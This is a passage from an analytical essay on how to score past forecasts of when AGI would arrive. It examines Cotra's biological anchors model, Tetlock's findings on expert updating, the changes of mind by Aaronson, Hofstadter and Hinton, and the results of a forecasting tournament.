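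A commenter then pointed out that in 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and that a remark he made in December 2022 implied a similar date. The commenter took 2028 as Yudkowsky's median and 2056 as Cotra's for an equally powerful system, and reckoned that Yudkowsky would prove closer than Cotra only if such a system arrived before 2037. That year is about halfway if errors are measured by the ratio between the predicted and actual waits from 2020, with predicted waits of 8 years for Yudkowsky and 36 for Cotra. If errors are measured in years, the halfway point is 2042.

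Yudkowsky answered that "I don't know" is better than a wrong number, and that he had told Cotra only the direction of her error. The commenter admitted that both of his dates were partly jokes. The bet was small and about human extinction, so a scorer should not treat it as a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

### Scoring an organisation that disagreed with itself

The two sides in this dispute were partly arguing about different questions, because a median alone is little help in deciding what a funder should do. Suppose the median time to AGI is 30 years and its chance of arriving is the same every year. The chance that it arrives is then 21% within ten years and 37% within 20. If money does ten times as much good in the cases where AGI arrives within 20 years, those cases account for 85% of the expected value under the formula used for Christiano's argument. A foundation could therefore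 sincerely expect AGI around 2050 and still spend most of its money as if it were coming before 2040.

A scorer can't infer the foundation's beliefs from its grants or the reverse, so it is better to score the two separately. It is also better to attribute each published forecast to the person who signed it, because averaging the forecasts would produce a belief that perhaps nobody held. Karnofsky made the 2016 forecast, and Cotra made the 30-year median forecast, which she shortened two years later.

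| What to score | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 forecast | Karnofsky's published text | Open until 2036; too loose to earn much credit or blame |
| The typical view around 2020 | Cotra's report, and a reply that accepted the description | About 30 years; open, and outside the scoring period |
| Grants | Karnofsky's stated reasons, and the memories of people who knew the staff | Probably aimed at earlier dates than the median |
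| Public message | The reports that it published | Long timelines were prominent before 2023 |

Yudkowsky's charge about the grants looks mostly wrong. Karnofsky wrote in 2016, long before anyone needed to defend the grants, that the chance of AI within 20 years had raised the priority of the work. The rest of the defence comes from the memories of people who knew or worked with the foundation, and Yudkowsky's account of what its staff told him is also from memory. A list of large grants made before November 2022, with the reasons recorded at the time, would be much stronger evidence than these recollections.

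Yudkowsky has a better case on the public message. Most readers of a long report remember the headline date and forget the probability attached to earlier years, so a foundation can prepare for AGI within 20 years while persuading others that they have 30. The reply that Open Philanthropy only meant to advance the discussion is about its intentions, not about whether the report led other funders and researchers to delay their work. Nobody in the exchange offered much evidence either way on that question.

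## Telling a change of mind from a defence of the old view

The dispute over Open Philanthropy turned largely on what people remembered believing, and memory causes the same trouble when forecasters say they have changed their minds about deep learning. Such a statement may report a real update, or it may defend the old view in apologetic language. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Does the person restate the old claim accurately?
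2. Do they say which part of it failed?
3. Do they change a probability or a forecast?
4. Do they change what they do?

The first step is to restate the old forecast accurately, because someone who misremembers it may see nothing to correct. In the best-known study of expert forecasting, run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, 284 experts made 28,000 forecasts about world affairs (Tetlock 2007, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a public talk). Many of them later claimed to have given the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had, according to *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book based on the study.

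### How far a belief should move

How far evidence should move a belief depends on how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true. Suppose someone gives a probability p that deep learning will be enough for AGI, and then sees results that are L times likelier if it is enough than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the new probability should be

pL / (pL + 1 − p).

Suppose the evidence is 5 times as likely if deep learning is enough for artificial general intelligence as it is if deep learning is not enough (L = 5). Someone who began at 20% should then move to about 56%, and someone who began at 2% should move to about 9%. Both would have updated correctly, though the first would now expect deep learning to be enough and the second would still think it very unlikely. The second person might look stubborn, but they would need an L of about 61 to reach 56%, and moving that far on weaker evidence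 would be an overreaction.

The gap should close as evidence builds up. After three independent results of the same strength, the person who began at 20% would be at 97% and the person who began at 2% would be at 72%. But results are seldom independent, so a dozen proofs from one model may provide little more evidence than one. A scorer can also approve of the move from 2% to 9% as a correct update and still think that 2% was a poor reading of the evidence in 2017.

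Experts tend to change their estimates too little. Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes made 59% of the change that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs made 19%. Some hedgehogs changed their estimates in the wrong direction. In the example above, a typical fox would go from 20% to about 41%, and a typical hedgehog to 27%. One reason is that few of the experts considered, without prompting, how likely the evidence would be if their own view were wrong, and L depends on that likelihood.

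Argument alone seems to move people even less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and skilled generalist forecasters debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Evidence with an L of 5 would raise the sceptics' forecast only to 0.6%, still far below 20%. These forecasts were about danger, though, not about deep learning.

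### When standing firm is right

If the evidence is about equally likely whether or not the old claim is true, L is close to 1 and the belief should stay the same. This happens when the claim never ruled out what occurred. Pearl's theorem about causes and correlations did not rule out a network learning about causes from what people had written, so he could accept GPT-4's results and keep the theorem. Marcus's conclusion that AGI will need more than deep learning did not rule out good chatbots, although several of his supporting claims nearly did. A forecaster can therefore be right to defend a conclusion and still need to correct the reasons for it.

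A claim that rules out very little is safe but deserves little credit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made such a claim on a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2009. In his December 2023 post *On being wrong about AI*, he recalled saying that he knew of no principle against superhuman AI but that, for all he knew, it was thousands of years away. He now regards this as a mistake. In the first reply to the post, the physicist Mark Srednicki called the claim "still the correct position" and saw no sign that even human-level AI was close.

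Srednicki said he would be impressed if an AI found the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, using only the elementary facts the proof needs. Naming a test in advance is good practice because it limits later excuses, but this test is difficult to run. Mathematicians found the proof in the 1940s, so it is in the training text of any current model, and a fair trial would need a model trained without it. Srednicki could therefore truthfully say that nobody has met his benchmark. His remark that he had seen nothing to suggest human-level AI was close would be much harder to defend, now that a single model can match human professionals on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

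### The defences experts use

Tetlock began his study after watching American political advisers explain away their failed predictions about the Soviet Union. He noticed that experts rarely said they had held the wrong theory. The table lists the main defences from his 2005 book and the 2007 talk, with an example of each from the argument over deep learning. Some of the examples are reasonable, so the last column gives a condition for accepting each defence.

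| Defence | Example | Acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast were not met | Marcus says that current systems use symbolic tools, so their success does not show that networks are enough | The forecast stated the condition |
| An outside event changed everything | A reader told Aaronson that nobody could have foreseen today's AI before the transformer | The event was outside the subject of the forecast, which a new kind of network is not |
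| It nearly went my way | Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that someone should train a chatbot on all the text on the Internet | A record from the time confirms it |
| Right, but early | Hinton said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing for radiologists but not the direction | The forecaster gives a new date |
| Nobody can predict such things | Aaronson considered giving up predictions altogether | The forecaster was equally modest beforehand |
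| It was the right mistake to make | Another reader told Aaronson that he had been "wrong for the right reasons" | The evidence at the time favoured the mistaken view |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | Researchers who gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years could say this | Only about one in twenty of their 5% forecasts comes true |
| Something else is the main issue | Sabien says that the choice of method was never a crux for Yudkowsky | Writing from before the outcome confirms it |

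A good check is whether the person would accept the same defence from an opponent. Collins notes that Tetlock's experts often called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none of them did the same for their rivals. Anyone who accepts "right, but early" from Hinton about radiologists should also consider accepting it from Marcus about deep learning hitting a wall. But if we accept this defence from both, we can score hardly any forecast on either side as wrong.

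Tetlock tested some of these defences by changing his scoring rules to favour the hedgehogs who used them, and the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. He also pointed out that those who expected to be proved right in the long run held such different theories that only a few of them could be right. The same is true in AI, where Marcus expects symbolic methods to prove necessary, LeCun expects world models to replace LLMs, and Amodei expects existing methods to be nearly enough.

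### Aaronson and three of his readers

Aaronson wrote his post because people worried about AI had dug up the 2009 podcast to ridicule him. He repeated what he had said, including the embarrassing part about thousands of years, and admitted that he should have taken more seriously the possibility of AI transforming civilisation within a decade or so. He then made six points in his defence. First, Yudkowsky had not expected progress to come from scaling neural networks either. Second, hardly anyone had, and those who did, such as Kurzweil, made other predictions so precise that their methods looked unsound. Third, even in hindsight he knew of no principle he could have used to predict what was coming. Fourth, once he saw the evidence, during the pandemic, he "updated, hard". Fifth, nobody yet knew whether LLMs would level off. Sixth, he had an idea about chatbots in 2014 but didn't pursue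 it because he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying it.

The point about Yudkowsky is true but does not help Aaronson, since an opponent's mistake does not make his own view better. The point about principles is stronger. If no sound method would have pointed to scaling, Aaronson cannot have been careless in failing to use one. But he could have done better just by giving the boom a reasonable probability, without predicting it.

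He reaches nearly the same conclusion himself. In 2009 he thought he was being as uncertain as possible, but he had placed the burden of proof only on people who expected a dramatic change, not on those who expected things to stay much the same. His lesson is that ignorance should never become an excuse for assuming, in practice, that little will change.

He said on the podcast that his uncertainty was "in the exponent". Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to take tens, hundreds or thousands of years gives it a 33% chance of arriving within a century. If that 33% is spread evenly over the exponent, from 10 years to 100, the chance of AGI within the 14 years between the podcast and the post is about 5%. Few people would ignore a 5% chance of something so important, but saying "it could be thousands of years" makes it seem safe to ignore.

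Aaronson also changed his work, spending two years at OpenAI studying how theoretical computer science could help with AI safety. His forecast moved in a clear direction, but by an unknown amount because he did not give a new date for AGI.

At the end of the post he asked readers whether they had foreseen the boom and, if not, how they should have been thinking. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has often written with Marcus, answered that he had not foreseen it in 2010, 2016 or 2019. He added that in about 1988 he had confidently predicted that nothing like YouTube would ever exist, because he did not realise how far bandwidth could grow. The admission is disarming, but it shows a very limited change of mind. Davis explained why his forecast about video was wrong but not why his expectations for AI were, and he wrote that this failing did not worry him much.

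Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, gave a more specific account. He wrote that in 2010 researchers thought they understood learning theory fairly well, and that it suggested progress of this kind should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Radically new methods might have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. He concluded that the field had greatly overestimated both its understanding of statistical learning and the complexity of human intelligence. Unlike Aaronson's claim, the theory Belkin described had ruled out what happened, so it needed a much larger correction. He also doubted that anyone could have foreseen the progress. This is the "nobody can predict such things" defence, but it is more persuasive from him than from most people because he explains what misled researchers.

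Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described a conflict he had first mentioned a decade earlier. He found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and thought they relied on little more than the assumption that exponential trends continue, but Kurzweil's past predictions had been more accurate than his own. Over time he had come to lean towards Kurzweil because of this record rather than Kurzweil's arguments. That is sensible if the record includes the failed predictions. Tetlock's hedgehogs sometimes got the most far-fetched predictions right, but they made many others that failed, and people mostly remember the successes.

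### Hofstadter's reversal

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about how a mind might arise from mechanical parts, argued in *The Atlantic* in January 2018 that Google Translate was shallow. When he asked it to translate a passage about a couple who each have their own car, the French version lost the distinction between "his" and "hers". He accepted that machines might one day translate novels and poems well, but only once they had ideas, emotions and experiences, which he believed was extremely far off. He was just as dismissive in 2022, when he and a colleague reported in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had given a date for the second time Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge.

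By 2023 Hofstadter's view was very different. In *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview by Kim, he recalled believing that it would take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near the human mind. Then computers won at chess and Go, and later they began to translate well, answer hard questions and write poetry. He described watching his core beliefs collapse as "a very traumatic experience". Asked how soon machines might eclipse people, he said part of him thought five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea.

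This was a very large update. If "hundreds of years" means an even chance within 300 years, and the chance is the same every year, he would once have given such machines about a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years. To raise that to 50%, he would have needed evidence about 21 times more likely if they were coming within 20 years than if they weren't. Two independent results, each with an L of 5, would be slightly more than enough. The update seems reasonable for someone who had thought computers should not be able to do most of these things for centuries.

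He also named a specific idea that had failed. His theory of the self depends on loops, in which a system represents and acts on itself. He told Kim that he would never have expected deep thought from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, as they do in an LLM. He may have conceded too much. Signals travel one way while a model produces each word, but that word then becomes part of the input for the next one. The whole process therefore contains a loop, which a model uses heavily when it writes out its reasoning.

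It is less clear how much of the reversal was new. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Gwern says Hofstadter had been expressing such worries in private since at least 2014, while people widely cited his public criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book opens with a meeting at Google where he told engineers he was terrified, partly because creativity might turn out to be easy to imitate. So in the 2023 interview he was partly changing his mind and partly admitting an older fear in public.

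Hofstadter did not come to admire the technology either. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities about the world. The warning is consistent with the interview, since a system can be unreliable now and still improve quickly. A scorer who saw only the warning might wrongly conclude that he had returned to his old view.

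### Hinton's two changes

Hinton may have changed his mind about backpropagation less than his public remarks suggest. In 2017 he said he wanted to throw it away, and Slashdot quoted him as "deeply suspicious" of it. In 2023 he warned that networks trained with it might soon outsmart people. But when Ford asked him in 2018 about the earlier remark, Hinton said that reporters had left out its context. He said he had been talking about how the brain learns, and that if the brain uses another method, it would be worth trying in machines. He had not meant that engineers should abandon a technique on which all successful deep learning depended.

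This explanation came well before ChatGPT, so hindsight about LLMs can't have shaped it. It also fits his later work: in December 2022, he published a way of training networks without backpropagation, partly as a possible model of the brain. His words support at most the belief that the brain probably had a better method and that AI might benefit from finding it, so he should not be scored as having predicted in 2017 that deep learning would fail.

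In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton gave up his belief that the brain has a better learning method than backpropagation. He told MIT Technology Review that LLMs have far fewer connections than a human brain but know hundreds of times more than any one person, so backpropagation might be the better method. He also told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. That May he gave a new estimate of five to 20 years, without much confidence. He left Google and, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), began a campaign to convince governments, companies and citizens of the danger.

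Hinton therefore meets all four conditions, but his error was unusual because he underestimated his own field. He had been working on neural networks since before Wright first spoke to him (Wright 2026, *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*). People can more easily admit that their life's work has succeeded beyond expectation than that it went in the wrong direction, even if the success is frightening. Hofstadter also told Kim that he had watched an interview in which Hinton partly regretted his work, so the two men's admissions are not entirely independent.

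| Person | Restates the old claim | Says what failed | Changes a forecast | Changes what they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Yes | Yes, the one-sided burden of proof | Direction only | Yes, worked on AI safety |
| Davis | Only that he did not foresee the boom | Not for AI | No | No sign of it |
| Belkin | Yes | Yes, the theory of learning | No | Yes, in earlier research |
| Norvig | Yes | Partly, his distrust of Kurzweil | Direction only | No sign of it |
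| Hofstadter | Yes | Yes, the pace and the need for loops | Yes, from centuries to 5–20 years | Little sign of it |
| Hinton | Yes | Yes, the brain's supposed advantage | Yes, from 30–50 years or more to 5–20 | Yes, left Google to campaign |

### Reputation, research and silence

There is little direct evidence on whether researchers lose or gain respect by admitting an error. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed scientists who had designed studies with their intellectual opponents, and asked whether the collaboration had been worthwhile. That question is related, but people who volunteer to let a rival test their theory are probably less afraid than most of being wrong.

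Public reactions differed from case to case. People mocked Aaronson for taking GPT-3 seriously when they thought it was a trivial trick, and others later mocked him for what he had said 11 years before it came out. Hofstadter's reversal brought him a great deal of attention, including a column in *The New York Times*, and Hinton became better known for his warnings than he had been for his research. Both were already famous, so their changes of mind were news. A less prominent researcher might get only the mockery. Collins also mentions the argument that people in public life are rewarded more for confidence than for accuracy. If so, a hedged correction is unlikely to attract much attention.

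If it is hard to admit being wrong, some people will change their research without saying so. Such changes should count, at least as evidence of a change in what they do. Belkin is a good example. Classical theory held that a model with far more parameters than training examples would memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues showed that errors on new examples can rise as a model grows and then fall again once it is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. He was already revising the theory four years before he told Aaronson how badly it had misled people.

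A change of research topic is weaker evidence of a change of mind. Money and students have flowed into work on LLMs, so a sceptic may have moved there for a grant. MIRI ended one programme because progress was slow, which had little to do with how well neural networks were doing. A scorer should look for a reason written down at the time, or for new work that would make little sense under the old view. Without either, the scorer should not count the move as a change of belief.

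Silence is even weaker evidence. People retire, change fields or die, and many never made a prediction that anyone remembers. Davis, Belkin and Norvig might have said nothing in public about their expectations if Aaronson had not asked. Suppose 90% of the people who change their minds never announce it, and 95% of those who don't never mention the subject again. If half of all forecasters changed their minds, the chance that a silent one did not is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. That is only one percentage point higher than before, so a scorer who lists the silent as holdouts would be wrong about nearly half of them.

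## What the record teaches about forecasting a change of method in AI

Aaronson asked his readers how they should have been thinking before language models took off, and they could more easily say what had misled them than what would have worked. Forecasters at the time extrapolated the growth of computing power, asked experts, argued from theory that deep learning had to fail, trusted the intuition of the researchers building the systems, or declined to forecast at all.

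Extrapolation is the easiest method to examine, because in 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a forecast with every step written out. Her report on "biological anchors" came slightly too late to be scored with the predictions of 2016–2019, but its steps can now be checked against several years of data.

### How the biological anchors calculation works

Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured training in arithmetic operations and used the human brain to estimate how many it would take.

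*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 guide on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how to estimate the brain's computing speed. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each passes on a signal about once a second, and a signal is worth about one operation, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra assumed that a machine would need ten times as many to match it.

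A network running at that speed would have roughly 10¹⁵ parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. From the way training costs had grown with the size of earlier networks, she estimated that training it would take

H × 10³⁰ operations.

H is the "effective horizon" in seconds, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A network that predicts words gets feedback almost immediately, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra didn't know which H a transformative model would need, so she used three ranges. She also made three estimates using other methods.

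| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training is like one person growing up, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15–20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
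| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15–20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are too low | More | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI, whose summary gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%. Alexander reverses these weights. The evolution anchor is the strangest. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, and Cotra assumed that 10²⁰ or 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm.

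The other half of the calculation concerns money. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ of them would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make that much computation affordable. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these trends make "effective compute" (the amount of computation times the efficiency of the algorithms) grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

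Ajeya Cotra's draft put the chance that a developer could afford a transformative model at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She took 2050 as her median. When she shared the draft, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", but the date became influential. Karnofsky wrote on his blog Cold Takes that he found hers the most informative forecast of transformative AI.

### Why a largely sound model gave a late date

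In February 2026 Alexander went back to the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on an analysis by John Crox, who had compared the growth that Cotra and Tom Davidson expected with Epoch AI's later measurements. (Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023.)

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
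| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3, and 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. The expected total is higher than the 2.5-fold growth above, probably because Cotra thought spending would rise especially quickly until 2025.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times as large. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, closing that gap takes

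11 / log₁₀(g) years.

The answer is about 20 years, or 2040, with g at 3.6, and about 11 years, or 2031, with g at 10.7. (Cotra's median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to the larger anchors.) Correcting only the raw computation moves the date from 2040 to about 2036, while correcting only the algorithms moves it to 2032. Most of the error therefore came from the estimate for algorithms, which Cotra had written was the input she had spent the least time on.

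Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, the winning system of 2012, with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought a transformative model would be harder to improve than an image classifier. But even 1.7 is far below 3.0, so her adjustment explains only part of the mistake.

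The larger problem was measuring progress on a task that had become easy. Paul Christiano had described the same problem in chess, in a comment that Alexander quoted in 2022. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. Measured against the 1995 standard, then, software matters much less than hardware. But nobody could have brought the 1995 program up to the 2015 level of play by adding hardware, so by the later standard software matters a great deal. Someone forecasting a change of method needs to measure progress against the later standard, which can't be done in advance.

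Testing the model's sensitivity did not reveal the problem either. In 2022 Alexander changed the weights of the anchors, the limit on spending, economic growth and both halving times, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift did not show that the model was robust, because he had made some inputs more favourable to early AI and others less favourable, so the changes partly cancelled out. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and prices, which made the model overconfident.

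Alexander concludes that the model was mostly right and its date about 20 years too late. He is fair to the model, since Cotra came close on spending and prices, and few people in 2020 expected companies to build data centres on this scale. But his verdict on the date is premature, because the data have refuted Cotra's growth rate but not yet her date. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, it gave 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes". This is agreement with opinion rather than with an outcome, and in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still gave a median of 2050 for its own definition of AGI.

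It is also too early to say whether the anchors were good estimates. Alexander argues that METR's time horizons rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, while Cotra's H is how long training must wait for feedback. A network trained largely to predict the next word, with almost the shortest possible H, can now do some tasks that take a person a day. If anything, that suggests training may need less computation than the medium-horizon anchor implies.

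### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky had attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's power at 10¹³ operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would reach that level by 2010, and expected human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived. In Yudkowsky's view, Moravec could extrapolate only the available computing power, while the date of AGI also depends on how fast knowledge of algorithms grows and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge.

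Cotra's model included a term for improvements in algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought it missed the invention of new ones. He argued that if the computing power needed for a task had halved as often in the past as she assumed, someone using only techniques from 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which he considered absurd. He expected researchers to find something better than deep learning before deep learning could produce AGI in the 2050s, so AGI would come by a route Cotra had not modelled, and probably sooner than she said.

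Two readers of that argument, Mark Xu and Vanessa Kosoy, worked out a partial answer. Xu suggested that each algorithm turns extra computation into better results only up to a point, that a new algorithm mainly raises that limit, and that researchers tend to find one soon after they have enough computation to use it. If so, progress can follow the growth of computation quite smoothly even as the methods change. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth curve would hold across very different algorithms, and nobody in the exchange explained why it should.

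Alexander thinks no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has happened. He counts the written reasoning of 2024 as a change in the trend, not a new paradigm. One critic replied that it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. The critic pointed out that GPT-5 probably took only two or three times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, so much of the progress must have come from somewhere else. Another reader objected that long chains of reasoning soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits how far they can replace bigger training runs.

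The strict and lenient rulings disagree here too. Under the strict ruling, written reasoning is a method Cotra could not have known about, and Yudkowsky gets credit for expecting one. Under the lenient ruling, engineers are still adjusting a network's weights to raise a reward, which is the approach he expected something else to overtake. Either way, he was right about the direction of Cotra's error in the growth rate. But he gave no growth rate himself, so no one in 2021 could have used his argument to estimate how much earlier to expect AGI.

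The critic also complained that Cotra had averaged absurd estimates with reasonable ones. An unreliable method can still produce a sensible average, so this is a good reason to distrust the anchors. However, the input that failed was a measured trend from a respectable paper, so the complaint does not explain what went wrong.

### Dating the next paradigm by the age of the last one

If AGI needs a method as novel as the transformer was, we can use Lindy's law to estimate when that method will arrive. In Alexander's version, a method that is T years old has a t/(T + t) chance of having an equally important successor within t years. This gives the 25% chance of a successor to the transformer within three years.

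The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in the method's life. If the method lasts L years, T/L is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within t years if L is less than T + t, that is, if T/L is more than T/(T + t). The chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t), which simplifies to the formula above.

Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks, which dates multi-layer networks to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010, allows a rough test of the rule. In 1970, the rule would have given an even chance of a successor by 1973, but none came for 40 years. In 2009, a year before modern deep learning arrived, it would have given only a 2% chance of that happening within a year.

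The rule looks much better when its forecasts are averaged over a method's whole life, but only because of how it works. It always gives a 25% chance that a successor will arrive within T/3 years, where T is the method's current age, and a successor does arrive that soon during exactly the last quarter of any method's life. For the multi-layer networks of 1967, that quarter began in 1999. The rule will therefore seem well calibrated on any collection of past methods, but it doesn't help us tell whether the current method has entered its last quarter.

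The answer also depends on which advance we count from. The chance of a successor within three years is 60% if we count from the written reasoning of 2024 instead of the transformer. People usually recognise a landmark only years later. Marcus did not mention the transformer when he surveyed deep learning seven months after it appeared, so the next landmark may already have been published.

Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because far more people work on AI than before and AI is beginning to help them. But he also argues that laboratories won't risk a new method while larger language models keep improving. If so, the date depends on when that improvement stops, not on the transformer's age. A new method would also take time to come into use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and the same delay would move the 25% mark from three years to eight.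 Alexander expects a much shorter delay because the computing power now exists. Even a successor as important as the transformer might not be enough for AGI.

### What happened when forecasters competed

The best recent test of expert judgement is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the four-month debate about threats to humanity in which neither side changed the other's mind. It included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate shorter-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

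| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

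Treating each of these as a forecast of a single event gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This comparison favors bold forecasters because all four events happened, so someone who gave 95% to everything would have done best. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. They also did not underestimate technology in general, since both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

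Individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat the trend program. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, where a trend is hard to beat, so these results do not settle whether extrapolation is the better guide to a change of method, when trends are most likely to break.

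It is too early to score the longer forecasts. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer difficult questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn a hard Atari game quickly. The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave 9%, but there were only five of them.

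As in the 2016 survey, the answers depended on how the question was asked. In a follow-up survey, experts of all kinds put the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year at 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100, even though any such year before 2070 would also count towards the 2100 figure. Hadshar also put some of the superforecasters' estimates into Cotra's model, which moved its median to about 2080. Nearly the same model has given dates of 2030, 2052 and about 2080, depending on who chose the inputs.

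The review found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, so we can't yet use that accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe.

### Was there a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that good forecasts of AGI's date would not arrive in time to be useful. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* opens with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were waiting. Three-quarters of those who were alone reacted, but only 10% did when two actors beside them ignored the smoke. In his view, smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and an alarm is useful mainly because it makes it socially safe to leave. He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would make it socially safe to react to AI.

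Yudkowsky argued that if inventors could not foresee their own breakthroughs, people with only average knowledge of the field had no chance of doing so. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

These are striking examples, but he chose them because they were underestimates. Moravec expected human-level AI far too soon, and so did Sutskever on his fastest schedule. The record of deep learning partly supports the point about insiders, since Sutskever and Amodei recognised the importance of large networks before most of the field, though neither could predict accurately when the results would come.

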